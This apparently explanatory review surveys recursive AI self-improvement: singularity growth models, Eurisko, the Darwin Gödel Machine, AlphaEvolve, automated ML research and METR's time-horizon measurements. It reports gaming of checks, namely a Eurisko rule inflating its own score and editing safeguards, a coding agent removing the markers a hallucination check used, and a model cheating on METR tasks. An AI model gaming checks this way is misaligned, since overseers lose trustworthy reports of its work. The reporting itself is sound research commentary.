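Engineers already used computers to design computers, yet chip progress had not accelerated in this way. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* attributes this to the difference between using computers and running on them. If Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, he guessed, a doubling might take 19 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what limited their pace. (A commenter disagreed, since engineers have to simulate a complex chip before they make it.) But if the engineers were programs running on the chips, chips six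 doublings better would let them work 64 times as fast.

Delays would shrink too. If the researchers needed ten years of their own working time to get past an obstacle after those six doublings, only about two months would pass in the outside world. This would require factories and laboratories to speed up as much as the researchers. Yudkowsky assumed that they did, and called the whole scenario unrealistic.

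### How little improvement is enough

Speed might not double in every round, because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore looked for the weakest improvement that would still make computing power infinite in a finite time. He found that this would happen if computing power grew with the square of accumulated knowledge. If it grew only in proportion to knowledge, the growth would be exponential.

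An infinite number of rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time, depending on how quickly the machines' speed grows from one generation to the next. Suppose the first round takes two years and later rounds shorten in proportion to the machines' speed. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, speeds run 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and by the hundredth generation each is only 2 per cent faster than the last. Yet the rounds take 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.125 and so on years, and all of them together take 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on years, and their total grows without limit. Ten rounds take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29. Speed then grows about tenfold every 4.6 years and never becomes infinite.

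*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that the singularity can be very distant if the growth exponent, p, is only slightly above 1. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, the formula reaches infinity after 10 years with p = 2, after 100 years with p = 1.1 and after 1,000 years with p = 1.01. In the last case, growth would rise only from 10 to 11 per cent a year over the first century, so nobody could tell it from an exponential.

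### Why the length of a round matters

In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, every gain speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that AI improves in rounds, because developers must finish an improvement before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it is fixed, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. With one-year rounds, only ten fit into ten years, and ten finite gains add up to a finite total.

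Compound interest illustrates the effect of the rounds. The table gives the balance after one year in two accounts that start with 1. One pays a fixed 100 per cent a year. The other pays a rate that rises in proportion to the balance, from 100 per cent on a balance of 1 to 200 per cent on a balance of 2, which corresponds to p = 2.

| How often the bank adds interest | Fixed rate | Rate that rises with the balance |
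|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 | 2 |
| Every month | 2.61 | 6.9 |
| Every day | 2.71 | 84 |
| Continuously | 2.72 | infinity |

At a fixed rate, daily and continuous interest give almost the same result, so a model of exponential growth can ignore the separate rounds of compounding. With the rising rate, only continuous interest produces an infinite balance. Under daily interest, the balance passes 100 billion within another ten days but always remains finite.

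Generation times can also change from round to round. Ord proves that growth then reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Larger gains therefore can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, but the gains don't have to increase. For example, if rounds last 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, and each adds 1 to the level, the level becomes infinite at the end of year four, even though the thousandth round improves it by only about 0.1 per cent.

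Ord illustrates the threshold with two extreme systems. Both start at level 1, and the first round takes a year. In one system, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level A by 2^A. The level goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after two years and one month it is a number with 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because the lengths of the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, have no finite sum. In the other system, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to the level. The level is about 70 after 50 years and a little over 500 after a century, and seven months later it is infinite. A forecaster interested in the next few decades would learn very little from knowing which system has a singularity.

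In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) confirm the effect of a fixed generation time with a different method. In their model, each improvement starts to help the research only after a fixed delay, and the level never becomes infinite, no matter how short the delay is.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Suppose each round takes a year and squares the level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the level remains finite at every date. The doubling time halves every year, rather than with every doubling as in Solomonoff's series.

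A shrinking doubling time is poor evidence of an approaching singularity, because either larger gains per round or shorter rounds can cause it.

Continuous models produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite only with a special formula, such as the one that multiplies A by its logarithm. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, obtains this formula by assuming that the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the AI engineers' intelligence. Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", also preferred it because he could not see how infinite knowledge would come "from a finite world". With rounds of a fixed length, this kind of growth needs no special formula. It occurs whenever each round's gain rises more than in proportion to the level, which Ord considers the default case.

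### Steps that cannot be hurried

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model, such as instructions and tools, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

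Two changes to Solomonoff's series show how much such limits matter. In one, no round can take less than three months. In the other, half of the original two-year round is factory work, which still takes a year in every later round. The table gives the number of years computing speed takes to double a given number of times.

| Doublings | Speed | Human researchers | AI researchers, no limit | Three-month minimum | One year of factory work |
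|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.9 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 18 | 3.99 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 million | 40 | 4.00 | 7.8 | 22 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, the first four doublings arrive on the original schedule. After that, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential at 16-fold a year. By year 5, speed has doubled nine times, whereas human researchers would have completed two doublings and be halfway through a third.

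Factory work has a much larger effect. The research part of each round shrinks from 12 months to 6, 3 and so on, but the factory still takes a year, so the rounds last 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years. Five doublings take about 6.9 years instead of 10. The pace can never exceed twice the old one, even if the researchers think a million times faster. If a tenth of the original round could not speed up, the limit would be ten times the old pace. (Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, from the study of programs that can run only partly in parallel.)

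These calculations assume that faster researchers finish their part of the work in proportionally less time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new version may take more work. Checking can then become the slow step even if no factory is involved.

### From a slow exponential to a fast one

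If generation times have a minimum and each generation improves the system by the same percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. While people do all the research, growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and eventually it flattens towards a ceiling.

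In the example with a three-month minimum, the acceleration ends after four doublings, which take 3 years and 9 months. Someone who saw rounds of 2, 1 and 0.5 years and extended the pattern would predict an infinite level at the end of year four, but the actual level would then be 32 times the starting one. Most of the growth would come later, during the fast exponential phase, and the length of that phase cannot be predicted from the acceleration.

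The ceiling could be lower than the highest physically possible intelligence. Ord's examples of lower limits include the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of training data on some subjects, and flaws in the system that started the process. The fast exponential growth is also uncertain. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling.

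Even with a plateau or a minimum generation time, the process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that AI research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds one credible. He thinks progress might flatten as the systems become more complex, even if AI could do everything human researchers do.

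### What a few rounds can show

Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In the chip industry, each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. With that increase, the model would reach infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. If each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last, it would also take longer than the last. The series also leaves out the rising cost of chip factories.

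The model also treats progress purely as an increase in speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky objects that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one, so better minds may matter more than faster ones. Solomonoff suspected that his own model underrated large machines, because all their parts can share what they know in full detail, whereas human scientists have to explain their ideas in words. Doubling a machine's size might therefore more than double its scientific output.

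Better measurements of these effects could not by themselves confirm or rule out a singularity, because both of Ord's conditions depend on every future round. For example, the first four rounds take the same time with or without the three-month minimum. Ord would still count increasing returns as some evidence for a singularity. He would also look at how far generation times can fall, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report them.

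Data from before AI takes over the research help even less. Kendiukhov points out that human intelligence hardly changed over that period, so any assumed relationship between researchers' intelligence and the speed of progress can fit the data with a suitable constant.

The early stages of a takeover would also be hard to notice. In one of Moravec's models, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. If people alone would double computing speed every two years, growth is only 10 per cent faster than that about seven years before the singularity, and twice as fast two years before it.

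Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could detect an acceleration. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the original pace, and only has to choose between steady growth and one specific alternative. With an illustrative growth exponent of 1.39 and improvements of 10 per cent each, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to choose with an error rate of 5 per cent. By then, the level would have risen 16-fold, and about two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity would have passed.

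## Programs that rewrite themselves, from Eurisko to coding agents

Solomonoff's and Moravec's models assume that each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Researchers can test this on programs that edit their own code. If improvement compounds, a later version should find more improvements than an earlier one given the same time and computing power. A rising score is weaker evidence, because a program that never edits itself can also reach higher scores by searching for longer.

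### Eurisko's rules about rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began planning the program Eurisko in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. AM rediscovered many known concepts and then stalled, apparently because its rules did not suit the new fields it opened up. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for Eurisko to study. He wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that this proved much harder than it had seemed.

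Eurisko stored its heuristic rules as lists of labelled properties, the same format it used for numbers and spaceships, so any rule could change itself or any other rule. Each rule had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which reflected how useful the rule had been and affected how readily the program used it.

Some of the new rules improved the search. Eurisko could multiply numbers quickly but took a long time to find all the ways to factorise one. From a few such experiences, it derived the rule that if a program will need the inverse of an operation even once, it should first look for a fast way to compute it. But rules like this were rare. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered 1,000 new concepts and kept 200, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled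 its own search, but these edits always caused bugs.

Other rules gained a high Worth without doing anything useful. Lenat found one that had nearly the maximum Worth because it looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could edit any safeguard he wrote in the same code, so he eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to edit.

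### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in the wargame Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, where players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet.

After many such rounds, Eurisko produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 50 ships and destroyed the whole enemy fleet. It won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

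Eurisko had learned in the first contest that the best value for almost any design choice was near the extreme but not at it, and this rule helped it quickly design a key ship for its fleet in the second. Much of the rest of the design relied on loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit.

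Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The tournaments therefore show that a program and an expert could improve a design together, but not that Eurisko could have kept improving by itself.

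### Why Eurisko ran out of improvements

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) looked for the reason in how the programs stored their ideas. AM wrote each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to the program for one useful concept often produced another. Removing one condition from a definition, for instance, gives a more general definition. But the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless or harmful rule.

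Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko in which small changes to a rule usually made sense. Eurisko could extend this language, and added seven useful types of property during its work on mathematics, but most of the design came from Lenat. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) also concluded that discovery programs need a notation whose form closely matches its meaning. How much Eurisko improved in each round depended on how often a small edit produced something useful, and the program could do little to raise that rate. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

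### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have made useful edits much easier to find, because a model trained on human code rarely proposes meaningless changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. In this experiment, the agent could change the software but not the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

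The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead. In every round it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent analyzes its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance, since a version that does badly now may lead to a better one later.

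After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers also ran versions that lacked one part of the design. The table gives their scores in per cent. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a smaller sample of tasks.

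| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 50 | 38 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39 | 28 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30 |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23 | 14 |

In the third row, which tests for compounding, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never helped to make further improvements. This version still achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, but its progress slowed early while the full system kept improving. Self-modification also made the improver more reliable. About 51 per cent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every change.

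A better improver therefore improved faster in this experiment, but the effect was modest. It also depended on the archive, because a program that always modified its latest version hardly progressed. The growth was not explosive either. Going from 20 to 50 per cent quadruples the odds, which amounts to two doublings in 80 rounds.

Some of the gains also depended on the model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but the one evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point when the researchers replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models. Eurisko's old problem also returned in a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

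The program could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Other systems have tried to remove this limit. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that makes the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score. As *What Improves, Who Drives It* stresses, an agent that solves more tasks is not necessarily better at producing improved agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed such systems, found that most level off quickly, and concluded that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

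### AlphaEvolve and Google's training costs

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, modifies other programs rather than its own code. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Some of these programs are used to train Gemini, so the improvements can feed back into AlphaEvolve.

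*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster, which according to Google cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. The effect was small because that piece took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

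This was a case of self-improvement, since a model helped make the training of its successors more efficient. But even if a new version found another 1 per cent every six months, training efficiency would take about 35 years to double. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. The published figures do not show whether later versions found larger gains because of the earlier ones.

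### Automated research on small language models

Small language models make good test cases because an agent can train one in minutes and see whether a change helped. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model, trains it for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the result is better. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them when tuning the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. Most adjusted existing settings.

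The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. It allows a comparison between AI systems and human programmers. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Some of the later records came from AI systems. *Aster* (2026) lists three such contributions, which cut the time by 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. Muon, a new training method that people developed for the contest, cut it by 21 per cent. Companies have since used Muon to train much larger models.

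None of these agents ran on the small models they were improving, so a faster NanoGPT does not make the agent any better at research. The experiments measure how much research an AI can do, but they lack the feedback that would make the gains compound.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used the speedrun to compare agents with people at equal cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

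METR used interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates to calculate that each further 1 per cent of speed took people about 16 hours of work, or 2,500 dollars. This cost hardly changed while the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That corresponds to a b of about zero in Jones's equation over one doubling of speed, compared with 0.2 for chips. METR doubted that the cost would stay so steady over a wider range, and the figures exclude earlier research that the contestants drew on.

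METR then ran six AI models on a record from March 2026, spending up to 10,000 dollars on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of 600 to 3,300 dollars. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, compared with the roughly 4 per cent that 10,000 dollars would have bought at the human rate.

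For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, at five times the cost. The contest's maintainer judged that about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's were good enough to adopt, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The exact horizons are uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon drops from 3,300 dollars to 120 if a 1 per cent gain costs people 1,000 dollars, and rises to 14,400 if the gain costs them 10,000. METR's software also used chips wastefully. The finding that the agents' returns fell faster than people's is more reliable, but it applies to models that companies have since replaced. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests left out Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.

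Newer models seem better at building on their own work. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks in speeding up AI software, and compared one long run with the best of two or four short runs that used the same total computing time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons. On the smallest tasks, which involved single operations, the best of four short runs did slightly better than the long run. The long run always won on whole systems, so the agents' later work there must have benefited from their earlier work.

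### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain the early lead and later stall of such agents by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

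Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second term covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 30 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, finds those ten times as fast as a person does (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). The table shows the share of all apples picked when the whole budget goes to either the robot or the person.

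| Budget | Robot only | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The curves cross at a budget of about 3.4, which is the robot's expenditure horizon. The best plan is to switch to people much earlier, after spending about 1.35 on the robot, because each further dollar then achieves more with a person. The model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. The robot picks 19 per cent of the apples with the first unit of spending and only 7 per cent with the second.

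In Cunningham and Shetty's model of automated research, each new AI model causes a single jump in progress, after which progress returns to the human pace until a more capable AI model arrives. Most other models predict a lasting increase in the speed of progress. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of the jump available in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work. They expect overall progress to look smoother because companies release AI models often and because people also use AI as an assistant, which the basic model leaves out.

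The model's sharp line between low and high apples is a simplification. For example, human discoveries can bring new improvements within an agent's reach, and the robot in the model never learns from its picking. But the model fits the speedrun results well, and it separates how many improvements remain from how many of those an AI can find, which a single measure of progress would combine.

### When the model itself improves

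A plateau reached with a fixed model is weak evidence about how a loop that retrains its model would perform. Zhang and colleagues kept their model frozen because training a new one was too expensive, and they list the frozen model as a limitation. In METR's tests, the older models found nothing and the newer ones found 1 to 1.5 per cent, so the plateau rises with newer models.

Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to this case by letting the robot grow as it picks apples. As with the neutrons in Fermi's reactor, growth accelerates only if each increase in reach yields enough apples to produce a larger increase. That depends on how densely the apples hang at the robot's current height, so growth could accelerate in a dense part of the tree and stop accelerating in a sparse one.

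Retraining doesn't guarantee an improvement. Models trained repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote can lose variety and get worse, which researchers call model collapse. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because every game of Go had a clear winner. Coding agents can often check their work by running a test, but much of AI research has no check as quick or reliable.

The best evidence on successive models comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well 20 models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems. The same separate agent wrote the code in every run. The best model, Opus 5.5, used 2.3 times less computing than each problem's best human expert to reach the same result, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4 times. The models' computing efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months after that. But the quality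 of their final results doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months, over the whole period.

Newer models therefore get to a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach has not been improving any faster. In the apple-picking model, this is a robot whose hands have sped up more than its reach has grown. The tasks also gave quick and clear feedback, which favours AI. The companies that built these models employed many researchers and bought more chips for each generation, so comparing generations cannot show how much of the gain came from the models' own work. Measuring that would require holding the people and chips fixed while each model trained its successor, then checking whether the gains grew.

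## Two measures of AI progress: task length and a benchmark index

To draw a growth curve for AI, researchers have to place old and new models on one scale. Ordinary tests do this poorly because their scores only run from 0 to 100 per cent. Today's models would all score near the top on a test easy enough for a model from 2019, and the 2019 model would score zero on a test hard enough for today's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale with no upper limit, called the 50 per cent time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

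### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, where Kwa and colleagues work, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average, and the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its success to the length of the task. The curve amounts to

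odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1 and the model succeeds half the time.

METR first reported a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 95 per cent of four-minute tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour ones.

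The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50 per cent rate doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

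METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. People attempt them without the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Horizons in other fields have grown exponentially too, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

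### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about ten times in six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the new values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
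| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Over the whole period the doubling time was still about seven months, but it was much shorter in recent years. The next table shows what each rate would imply a year after Opus 4.5.

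| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The choice of starting year therefore changes a one-year forecast by a factor of five. The choice of tasks also matters. On the enlarged set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These changes helped cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same.

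ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another source of error. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even if only a few people tried the task or nobody finished it. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number would not change the doubling time. The doubling time would change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

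### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The short tasks no longer help measure the newest models, because Claude Opus 4.6 solves 98 per cent of the 82 shortest ones, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. The newest models' results therefore depend on a few long tasks. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

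Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Extrapolating the three growth rates in the table to that month gives about 10, 13 and 19 hours. All three fall within the interval, so this result can't distinguish a doubling time of seven months from one of three months. In June METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tasks.

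In November, METR responded with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that included harder, much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where success required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks, but they have no automatic way to mark the choice of a research direction. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well models can do the parts of research that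 are hardest to check.

### The case for a steady exponential

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential to the horizon itself. In the 2025 data this line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation, and the exponential did much better than a linear or hyperbolic fit. METR rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Forecasters of aircraft speed had the same difficulty.

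*How to game the METR plot* objects that the logistic fit almost automatically produces a straight line on the logarithmic chart. Suppose METR had spread its tasks evenly across the roughly ten doublings from one minute to 16 hours, with as many tasks between one and two minutes as between eight and 16 hours. Each additional 10 per cent of tasks solved would then raise the horizon by about one doubling. If new models solved another 10 per cent every seven months, the horizon would grow exponentially while their test scores rose linearly.

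The objection is right about the source of the exponential shape, but the fit does not guarantee that models solve more tasks at a steady pace. If progress in the plain scores had slowed, METR's line would have curved.

Forecasts from the steady trend have been too low since 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, notes that the trend implied a task length of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The central estimate for Mythos Preview had nearly reached that level by May.

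### The case for faster growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, assumed that the trend would speed up. In the superexponential version of its timelines model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 1.15.

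The group also had a reason besides the data to expect this. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The group's later AI Futures Model relates the horizon to computing power and software progress instead of the date, but still allows each doubling to need less progress than the last.

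The record gives this view some support. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But the curve in *AI 2027* rose too fast. A commenter under tdo's post pointed out that the curve showed an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon rose by only half between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

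Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's horizon was 111 times the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 114 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario's curve. These figures show that the scenario overrated AI at everyday work, but they don't show that its curve was wrong for the benchmark, because they come from messier tasks than METR's. The scenario may have been too cautious about the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that research at Anthropic has sped up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

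A shrinking doubling time may also reflect the unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

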